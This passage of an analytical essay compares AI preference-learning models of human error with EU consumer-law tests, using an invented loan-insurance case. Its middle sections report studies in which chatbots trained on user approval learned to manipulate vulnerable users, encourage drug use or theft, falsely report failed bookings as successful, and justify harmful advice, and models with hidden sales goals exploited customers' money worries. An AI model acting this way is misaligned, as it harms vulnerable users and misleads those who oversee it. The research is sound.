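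Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable split takes a single symbol. They exclude such cases by requiring that the language can express a few basic operations briefly. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed split remains a problem. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function takes almost no extra code, so choosing the simplest program can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

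#### Normative assumptions

The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people want or how rational they are that observing their behaviour cannot establish. One example is the belief that a borrower who cancels her insurance policy when she learns it was optional never wanted it. The Boltzmann model is another, because it assumes that the option people choose most often is the best one for them.

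People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest ones will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data. They also suggest looking at how a person arrives at a choice. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. An observer could tell which is true from her reasoning, but only if they already knew how to interpret what goes on in her head.

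Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting purchases that they really like the products. Developers who train chatbots on users' approval run a similar risk.

### Writing known biases into the model

A preference learner can assume that people have certain biases that psychologists have described. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) keeps the random noise of the Boltzmann model but adds false beliefs and a tendency to give in to temptation.

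They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, and she prefers the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

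Evans and colleagues applied this to someone walking through a small town to find a meal. On one walk she heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. On another she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. The standard model can explain the first route only as noise. The extended model can infer that she wanted to eat at the café but gave in to temptation on the first walk, and that she anticipated the temptation on the other.

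In a test with three walks, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts, while a model extended to include temptation gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues then showed the walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent also thought she preferred the café.

With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the human result is compatible with an even split. The walker was also imaginary and had no true preference to check against, so the result shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble other people's. In other experiments, though, people readily explained her routes by temptation or false beliefs. Evans and colleagues also had to decide that her preference is the one she would have without discounting. Someone who thinks an unplanned doughnut can be a real pleasure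 might disagree.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. A learner that models only impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and a system meant to help her might then delete her draft so that she can do it again.

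### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, to try to avoid naming the biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also trained one version on tasks in which the person's goals were already known, and for the other they assumed that the person was close to rational.

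Shah and colleagues simulated people as travellers on maps of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares of each map. Some travellers planned perfectly, some gave in to temptation or looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a version that made Boltzmann-style random errors. The researchers inferred the rewards from the travellers' moves and then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred values.

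On average across all travellers, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. The version with known goals collected 89.5 per cent, and the version that assumed near-rationality collected 86.4 per cent. The same kind of network collected 79.7 per cent when the researchers trained it to treat everyone as a Boltzmann chooser, and 67 per cent when they trained it to treat everyone as perfect.

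But the neural network was a rather poor planner. For travellers without bias, an exact planning algorithm collected 98.1 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. The exact algorithm also did well with most of the biased travellers as long as they made no random errors, even though it wrongly treated them as perfect. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a traveller who takes a foolish route but still ends up at the best square reveals where that square is. This is less reassuring for shopping, where a bias can change which product people buy as well as how they get to it.

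When Shah and colleagues left out the step that started the network off as a rational planner, their method collected only 2.6 per cent of the reward. Yet this version, which had learned almost nothing about what the perfect traveller wanted, predicted her moves on new maps correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that included the step. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this, so a company can't show that its system has learned what customers want merely by showing that it predicts their purchases.

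### Different β for different people and kinds of feedback

A less ambitious change is to keep the Boltzmann model but use a different β for each type of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) examines six types, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. It treats each as a choice from a set of possible responses. Someone who corrects a robot's movement, for example, chooses one correction out of all those she could have made. The same formula can then cover all six, but people may be much more reliable at comparing two movements than at demonstrating a good one.

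*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β to real data for each type of feedback improves learning, in simulations and in a user study, and that overestimating people's rationality is especially harmful. With only a few choices, a learner that assumes a high β treats every slip as strong evidence and may draw the wrong conclusion. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β leaves the ranking intact, because the proof assumes unlimited data from people who otherwise fit the model.

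Fitting β also helped when people had systematic biases. A lower β makes the learner give less weight to each choice, so a biased choice misleads it less when the learner also has better evidence. Lowering β can't correct the case of the 70 signatures, because with any positive β the model predicts that most people will choose the better of two options.

Designers could also give each person a separate β. Suppose one rater prefers the first of two answers 73 per cent of the time and another does so 95 per cent of the time. If both think the first answer is better than the second by 1 unit of utility, their β values are 1 and 3. But the same choices would result if both had a β of 1 and the second rater saw a gap three times as large. Designers can separate reliability from strength of feeling only by assuming that raters share the same utilities, and raters often don't.

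A bias can even make preferences easier to learn if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with two rewards within reach. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are worth, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so a learner that knows she is optimistic can infer which one she prefers.

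### Raters who want different things

Much of what looks like error is disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. This idea is close to McFadden's reading of the formula, in which the unexplained part of a choice may be a good reason that nobody recorded.

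Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 per cent gain 10. Users gain 1.2 units on average, but four out of five prefer answers without the information, so training on comparisons will teach the chatbot to leave the grant out. Comparisons record which answer a user prefers but not how strongly. The researchers prove that, when hidden context is present, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the highest average utility.

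They also prove that if a Bradley–Terry learner receives comparisons of all pairs equally often, it instead ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each would win against the others. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 51 per cent of the time, A to C 55 per cent, and B to C 90 per cent. A beats both rivals but wins only 53 per cent of its comparisons on average, while B wins almost 70 per cent. The learner ranks B first because so many people prefer it to C, even if nobody intended to use C. But when differences between people affect all options in the same random way, the learner usually ranks options correctly by average utility.

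Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or followed different criteria. The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful of two answers in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The learner had no information about which criterion each comparison used.

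When the researchers trained the model on only one kind of comparison, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness. The figure fell to 53 per cent when they trained it on both kinds together, so the method had detected that something besides the answers affected utility. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

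| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring judges each answer by a value near the bottom of its range of predicted scores. The improvement came from this rule, because the distributional model without it did worse than the standard one. The rule suits harmful answers, where one serious objection should often be decisive. For other questions it would give a few dissatisfied raters something close to a veto, which designers would have to justify separately. The method also can't detect a bias that all raters share, because that bias wouldn't make them disagree.

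Finding out who disagrees with whom is harder still. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, not just comparisons of two. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each anonymous rater compares only one pair, every pair comes out at 50 per cent, just as it would if everyone answered at random. Full rankings would reveal the two camps, because nobody would put B first.

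### How wrong the model can be

All these methods rely on a model of human choice that is at best roughly right, so it matters how much error in that model they can tolerate. Skalse and Abate worked this out for a learner with unlimited data. If the learner only has to find the best course of action, the Boltzmann model works as long as people choose the best action in each situation more often than any other. This condition permits many biases, but the people who chose electricity tariffs without help probably didn't meet it.

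A learner has much less room for error if it must rank all courses of action correctly, perhaps because the best one may be unavailable. The only mistake it can safely make is a wrong β. A learner that assumes perfect choices cannot safely make any mistake, which supports the common preference for the Boltzmann model.

In these results, any difference in the ranking, however slight, counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured how far the inferred goals are from the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They found that very small differences in behaviour can correspond to very large differences in goals. In the simplest case, a borrower who refuses the insurance 51 per cent of the time and one who refuses it 49 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but a Boltzmann learner infers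 that they have opposite preferences.

Choices reveal only the product of β and utility, so the borrower's even choices may mean that she is almost indifferent, or that the decision matters greatly to her and she is badly confused. Unless β is known, we can't conclude from those choices that a mistake about her would do little harm.

Skalse and Abate also examined errors about time and about consequences. Many models include a discount rate, which is how much less people value a reward because it comes later. If the learner's rate differs at all from the person's, there is no longer a guarantee that the inferred goals are within 0.5 of the true ones, a distance that Skalse and Abate describe as very large. The same is true if the learner is wrong about what the person expects to result from her actions. If a borrower signs for the insurance because she falsely believes she will lose the loan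 without it, a learner that assumes she knows the facts may draw entirely the wrong conclusion from her signature.

These worst-case results show that the error will be large for some goals, but not that it is usually large. Shah and colleagues found that an algorithm with the wrong model of their travellers could often still infer the travellers' goals quite well. The discount rate is also irrelevant when a rater compares two answers and her choice has no later consequences for her. Skalse and Abate note that designers could avoid some of the failures by limiting which goals the learner considers possible, but only if the person's real goals are still among them.

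## Chatbots trained on user approval: the effect on an easily influenced minority

A preference learner with a wrong model of people's mistakes infers their preferences incorrectly. A chatbot trained on its users' approval can do more damage, because its answers also influence that approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what such a chatbot learns when a few users approve of answers that harm them.

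Companies have good reasons to train chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks are free, unlike paid raters' judgments, and satisfied users are good for business. But each click rates a single answer, so the usual training on comparisons between two answers doesn't work directly. The researchers instead used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which makes a chatbot more likely to give answers like those users approved of and less likely to give answers like those they disapproved of.

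### The simulated users

The researchers used language models to simulate the users. One model wrote about 130,000 different openings for four kinds of conversation. Some users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drinking, and others asked whether they should try something risky for the first time. A third group wanted to book a ticket or a table, but the booking system always failed. The rest asked about politics.

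Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these, generated new conversations with it, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, but larger Gemma 2 models also became more harmful.

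The researchers measured harm by having GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the conversations. For the advice on risky actions, they counted how often the simulated user took the action.

When all users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbots learned to give them within a few rounds. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace. The chatbot called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. A booking chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

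The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. A gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, while other users with the same problem wanted it to advise against overspending. The chatbot was not told what each user wanted, but it saw notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on its advice, and the rest as independent.

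Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. In one comparison, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked a chatbot trained on 10 per cent gameable users whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot told him to take the drug when the notes on him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but advised against it when they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

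The share of users who were gameable made almost no difference to how badly the chatbot treated them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a blog post about the experiment, suggests that the harm depends on the number of gameable conversations in the training data, not their share. If so, being a small minority would not make gameable users any safer on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

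### How approval rewards exploitation

Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are gameable. The ratings in this table are invented but follow the pattern of the experiment.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from 980 other users | Rating from 20 gameable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone against the harmful plan | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

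Training that treats ratings as utility favours the last row. The other users do not protect the 20, because the chatbot can keep the other users' approval by continuing to treat them well. The developer sees the average rise by 0.12 and may take this for a small improvement. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two harmful ones.

Standard tests did not detect the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, and one for toxic language. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as before training. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the test questions suggested that the user was gameable.

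The chatbot needs a way to recognise gameable users, but the cue can be arbitrary. In one variant, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use this cue even faster than the description of gullible users. In another variant, the openings were identical, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the conversation. Half the users were gameable, and the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with them and in 20 per cent of those with other users.

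The size of the minority matters again when the chatbot cannot clearly tell which users are gameable. With the ratings in the table, encouragement gains 6 points from a gameable user and loses 6 from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, even a slight sign that a user is one of them is enough. If 2 per cent are, the sign must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A small minority is therefore safer when little distinguishes it from other users, but a chatbot that keeps notes on its users has more evidence for telling them apart.

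### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to each round of training. This reduced harm only slightly, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the chatbots' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

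In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most harmful examples, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The researchers suspect that if users consistently prefer the slightly more harmful of two acceptable answers, the chatbot's answers keep getting more harmful. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions said customers could not see the error messages. A more capable filter might catch more, but would not solve the problem of the borderline examples.

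Reading the therapy chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because when the researchers asked it to write out its reasons before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) extended these simulations and concluded that safety training can reduce or increase the harm, depending on how the simulation is designed. The researchers had to add users who did not reward harmful answers to the conversations about politics and risky actions. They also had to make the differences between users clearer, because the original messages varied too little in how gameable their writers seemed. The finding about targeting is therefore best supported where the chatbot has a clear sign of which users are gameable.

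### What simulated users can't show

The instructions to the rating model determined that some users would reward harmful advice. The experiment shows that a chatbot can find and exploit such people if they exist, but the 2 per cent figure is not an estimate of how common they are. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as the booking system that always fails and the risky actions that are always enjoyable. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users behaves this way.

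That is a good reply to the objection that most people would not thank a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, but a weaker one to doubts about user feedback as a training signal. Real users seldom click to rate a response, and someone who relapses after following a chatbot's advice may come back and complain.

The harm scores are also flawed because, for topics such as overspending, the scoring model counted encouragement as harmful only if it also detected that the user was gullible. It may have missed some bad advice to other users, which would make the targeting look more precise than it was. The experiment with favourite colours partly reduces this concern, since no one was described as gullible in those notes.

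### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot flattered people excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

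According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction.

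The episode supports the experiment by showing that good average ratings can accompany harmful answers to real people, but it does not show that GPT-4o singled anyone out. OpenAI said that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. The update changed the chatbot's manner towards people in general, which is probably why OpenAI heard about it within days. If the chatbot had flattered only 2 per cent of its users, far fewer people would have noticed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, so that 2 per cent would still have been 10 million people.

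### Evidence from real users and newer models

Other developers have seen milder effects of training on approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, which users often give at the end of a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) likewise reports that users of a public chatbot tend to click thumbs-up during the pleasantries at the end of a conversation. The chatbot's developers chose to use predicted clicks only to help rank candidate answers, rather than train on them directly.

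*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which bears more directly on harm, examined real feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It found that conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Where a distortion seemed to have actually occurred, approval was above average if it affected the user's picture of reality, but well below average if it affected their value judgments or actions. People may notice more easily that they have acted against their own wishes than that they believe something false, in which case thumbs-up ratings would be particularly poor protection against false beliefs.

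Experiments with hidden sales goals give stronger evidence that users can approve of a chatbot that harms them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from a chatbot with a secret objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the chatbot as helpful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also tested people, in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Jiang and colleagues report its finding that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds, so counting manipulative answers isn't enough to measure harm.

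Jiang and colleagues tested whether 15 models would exploit a weakness that a customer mentions. In one of their 540 invented scenarios, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model always recommended the refund. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

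The researchers compared each such customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue, to separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship. Across the nine open models, a sales goal led the models to use the customer's situation as a sales argument more often, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for their counterparts. For anxious customers, it was 6.7 points larger. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries in this way. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the hidden goal, and GPT-5.4-mini used money worries as a sales argument less often than it used the absence of them, so developers can apparently prevent this behaviour.

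These models exploited customers because they were instructed to, not because training on user approval had taught them to. The study did not test whether anyone would follow the advice. It does show that many current models need no special training to use a customer's disclosure against him, which makes it more plausible that rewarding approval could bring out the same behaviour.

### Testing the finding against the vulnerable-group rule

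The UCPD would apply only if the chatbot's answers were likely to distort a transactional decision, such as whether to keep paying for the service. Advice to take drugs can be terrible without affecting any purchase. If the flattery keeps gullible users subscribed, the vulnerable-consumer exception in Article 5(3) still requires that those users form an identifiable group, that the practice affect "only" that group, and that the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect.

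#### Whether the group is identifiable

The simulated gameable users fit the article well, because their notes described them as gullible and the article lists credulity. The users who liked red would be even easier to identify, but their taste in colours did not make them vulnerable. A real developer might know only that certain people approved of harmful answers. If that approval alone defines the group, the test is circular, as it was for the telephone company's letter.

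The weaknesses that Jiang and colleagues studied fit the article's list less well. Models exploited distress and lack of money, and neither is clearly on the list. They used customers' lack of knowledge, which is closer to credulity, less often than they used customers' knowledge. The wording proposed in November 2026 might cover severe distress, but lack of money remains a harder case.

#### Whether the effect is confined to the group

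With clear notes and 2 per cent gameable users, the harm stayed almost entirely within the gameable group. With identical openings, it also reached a fifth of the conversations with other users, which would not satisfy a strict reading of "only". If those rates held in a population of 1,000 with 20 gameable users, the chatbot would give harmful answers to 15 gameable users and 196 others. However, Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the size of the group. Users who wanted to hear "no" may well ignore the encouragement, so the harmful answers could affect the decisions of fewer people than receive them.

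Lies about failed bookings work on everyone, because no customer can see the error. A court could apply the ordinary rules on misleading practices to these lies, and to a general change like the GPT-4o update if it distorted the average consumer's decisions.

The targeted-group rule may fit better than Article 5(3) when a chatbot treats gullible users differently, because it can apply even if the practice also affects other people. But nobody at the company chose the group, so a court would have to decide whether a trader directs a practice at people when its software has learned to pick them out.

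#### Whether the developer could foresee it

OpenAI could hardly have claimed in April 2025 that a sycophantic chatbot was unforeseeable. It said it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was already researching users' emotional reliance on chatbots. Williams and colleagues had published their experiment the previous November. Foreseeing the effect on a vulnerable group is a stricter condition, and OpenAI wrote that a year earlier it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

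A developer that now trains a chatbot on clicks and lets it keep notes on users has less of an excuse. The developer can predict that gullible or dependent users may reward answers that harm them, even if it can't predict that the chatbot will single out people who like red.

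## One loan offer under both models

This section applies the legal test and the Boltzmann choice model to the same decisions about an invented loan offer. The offer is loosely modelled on Compass Banca's, but none of the figures come from a real lender.

The lender randomly divides 2,000 borrowers into two equal groups. It offers the first group insurance when they sign for the loan, and 70 per cent accept. It offers the second group the same policy at the same price a week later, and 20 per cent accept.

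### What a preference learner infers

As before, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 turns an acceptance rate of 70 per cent into a utility gap of ln(70/30) = +0.85 in favour of the policy, where ln is the natural logarithm. The choices a week later give ln(20/80) = −1.39. The learner would therefore infer that borrowers like the policy if it were trained only on the first set of records, and that they would rather not have it if it were trained only on the second.

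Mixing the records does not solve the problem, because the policy's apparent value to borrowers would depend on how often the lender used each way of selling it. With equal numbers from both groups, the overall acceptance rate is 45 per cent and the inferred gap is −0.20. If 95 of every 100 records came from the signing, the gap would be +0.73.

A designer could instead treat "insurance at the signing" and "insurance a week later" as two different options, each with its own utility. The model would then predict sales very well, but it would imply two answers to whether a borrower is better off with the policy.

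### What a court would do with the two figures

A court would compare the two figures. Most borrowers accept the insurance when it is offered at the signing, and most decline when it is offered a week later. Because the lender assigned borrowers to the two groups at random, the first group is unlikely to have wanted insurance much more than the second. The difference is therefore strong evidence that the way the lender made the offer changed people's decisions, and the court does not have to find out which of the 700 buyers would otherwise have declined.

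Besides changing borrowers' decisions, the practice must have appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed one. The lender could argue that nothing impaired that ability at the signing and that the later figure is too low. Some borrowers who wanted the policy may have forgotten about it or had no patience for more paperwork once they had their money. If so, the delay would explain much of the difference.

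A third group of borrowers would help to settle this. They would receive the offer at the signing, but only after the clerk had explained that the policy was optional. If about 20 per cent accepted, misunderstanding would account for nearly all of the difference, and a court could find the original offer misleading. If 65 per cent accepted, the explanation would have had little effect. The authority would then have to look for another cause, such as pressure from the clerk, and the lender's argument about forgetfulness would become more plausible.

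Since *Compass Banca*, the authority also has to show that the effect occurs among reasonably careful people. Suppose a quarter of the borrowers at the signing read both contracts, and 25 per cent of them bought the policy, compared with 85 per cent of everyone else. The overall figure is still 70 per cent, but the practice seems to have had little effect on those who read both contracts. Whether it distorted the average consumer's decision depends on whether the court expects him to read both contracts before he signs, which an experiment cannot determine.

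National law determines who has to prove what, but Article 12 of the UCPD requires member states to let courts demand evidence for a trader's factual claims where this seems appropriate. Courts must also be able to treat the claims as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. If the lender said its clerks told every borrower that the policy was optional, a court could ask it to prove this.

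### Adding a vulnerable tenth

Now suppose the lender telephones every borrower a week after the signing to offer the insurance, instead of offering it at the signing. Among nine tenths of the borrowers, 20 per cent accept, as before. The remaining tenth have memory problems, and 90 per cent of them accept.

| Borrowers | Number | Accept by telephone | Inferred utility gap at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
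| With memory problems | 100 | 90 (90%) | +2.20 |
| Others | 900 | 180 (20%) | −1.39 |
| All | 1,000 | 270 (27%) | −0.99 |

People in poor health may have good reasons to want insurance against illness, so the 90 per cent acceptance rate does not by itself prove that the calls distort anyone's decision. The lender therefore also sends the offer by letter to a random sample of borrowers, who can reread it and discuss it with a relative. By letter, only 20 per cent of those with memory problems accept. The rate among the other borrowers is also 20 per cent, the same as by telephone.

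The average-consumer test does not detect the harm, because the average borrower declines the loan whether the offer comes by telephone or by letter. The vulnerable-group rule can detect it, because the average borrower with memory problems accepts by telephone and declines by letter. That rule also requires that the lender could have foreseen this effect, which is plausible for a company that telephones thousands of people.

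The rule's reference to "only" an identifiable group concerns the people whose behaviour the practice distorts, not everyone who buys, so the rule can apply even though two thirds of the buyers have no memory problems. Those other borrowers bought the policy just as often by letter, so there is no sign that the telephone calls distorted their decisions. A court that had only the list of buyers could easily conclude that the calls had affected them too.

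A learner that pools all the borrowers infers a gap of −0.99 and predicts that each has a 27 per cent chance of accepting. It badly underestimates how often the vulnerable borrowers accept. Yet a system that relied on it would recommend the policy to nobody. That is probably right for most of the vulnerable borrowers too, if their answers to the letter reflect what they want.

A learner that fitted a separate utility for borrowers with memory problems would do worse. It would infer a utility of +2.20, as if they wanted the policy far more than anyone else does. A system that acted on this estimate would offer them more insurance. Treating people individually helps them only if the learner also has a good model of their individual mistakes. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot had information that distinguished the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful answers, so it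 could single them out.

### Random mistakes and steered choices

A designer who knows that some borrowers are vulnerable might give them a lower β to reflect that their choices are less reliable. Suppose they like the policy as little as the others do, with a true gap of −1.39. The model predicts that 33 per cent of them will accept with β = 0.5, and 47 per cent with β = 0.1. At β = 0 it predicts 50 per cent, and any positive β gives a lower figure.

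A low β describes someone who chooses almost at random. The borrowers in the example are much more predictable, because nine out of ten do what the caller wants. A negative β could produce the 90 per cent, but it would mean they tend to choose whatever is worse for them, so the model would also predict that they usually turn down a policy they need.

A better description adds a term s for the pull towards the option that the seller prefers:

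P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βU + s)))

U is the utility gap between having the policy and not having it. With β = 1 and U = −1.39, a pull of 3.58 gives the observed 90 per cent. The formula also fits the original offer at the signing, with a pull of 2.23 if the later offer exerted no pull.

The telephone sales alone cannot establish that the pull is 3.58, because a true gap of +2.20 with no pull would fit them equally well. The two explanations predict different sales for a second caller who earns more if borrowers decline, and who argues against the policy as effectively as the first argued for it.

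| Assumption about the vulnerable borrowers | Accept when the caller favours the policy | Accept when the caller opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| They want it (U = +2.20, β = 1, no pull) | 90% | 90% |
| They don't want it and choose unreliably (U = −1.39, β = 0.1, no pull) | 47% | 47% |
| They don't want it and follow the caller (U = −1.39, β = 1, pull of 3.58) | 90% | 0.7% |

Real borrowers are unlikely to fit the last row exactly. A caller may find it easier to talk people into a purchase than out of one, and some members of the group will resist better than others. But a pull in one direction is much closer to the legal idea of distortion than a low β is, because it comes from a particular sales practice and disappears when that practice stops.

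### How the two models differ

| Point of comparison | Average-consumer test | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Whether the average consumer would probably have decided otherwise | A probability for each choice |
| Source of the imagined buyer | Partly observation, partly what courts expect of buyers | A fit to recorded choices, or the designer's assumption |
| Mistakes covered | Those that a trader's practice causes | Any choice of a worse option, treated as random |
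| Result | A ruling on a practice | A value for an option |

A threshold can hide how many people a practice affects. Suppose one lender's presentation raises acceptance of the policy from 20 to 45 per cent, and another's raises it from 45 to 55 per cent. The first changes the decisions of at least 250 borrowers in every 1,000, but most borrowers decline either way. The second may change only 100 decisions, yet it moves the majority from declining to accepting. A court that equated the average consumer with the majority would find a distortion only in the second case. The model with a pull ranks the cases more sensibly, with an effect of 1.19 in the first and 0.40 in the second. Recital 18 does not tie courts to majorities, so a judge could reach the same result as the model, but would need another reason to say that the average consumer decided differently.

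Judges also use the imagined buyer to decide how much protection consumers should have, as *Who is the average consumer?* points out. Hinrichs and De Hert quote the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held in the 1920s that lawmakers cannot write law for actual individuals and must instead imagine a person, whom they keep adjusting to social reality. The rationality parameter β has no such second purpose. Designers often set it to 1 without estimating it, but none would defend that value by saying that people ought to choose that reliably.

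This makes it risky to copy a legal presumption into a learner. A court may decide that a borrower should have read a clear notice that the policy was optional, and that she must bear the consequences if she did not. That decision would not show that she wanted the policy, but a learner that presumed she had read the notice would treat her signature as good evidence that she wanted it.

Finally, a court can ban the offer at the signing without deciding whether the policy is worth its price. After such a ban, the lender can still sell the insurance a week later, and a fifth of borrowers may go on buying it. A preference learner, by contrast, has to put a value on the policy, even for borrowers whose answer depends entirely on when they receive the offer.

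### Setting aside suspect choices

Economists who evaluate public policy face the same difficulty, because they traditionally judge what is good for people by what they choose. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a rule for people whose choices conflict. Roughly, option x is better for someone than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. By this rule, a borrower who would decline the policy both at the signing and a week later is better off without it. The rule does not determine which option is better for a borrower who would accept at the signing but decline a week later.

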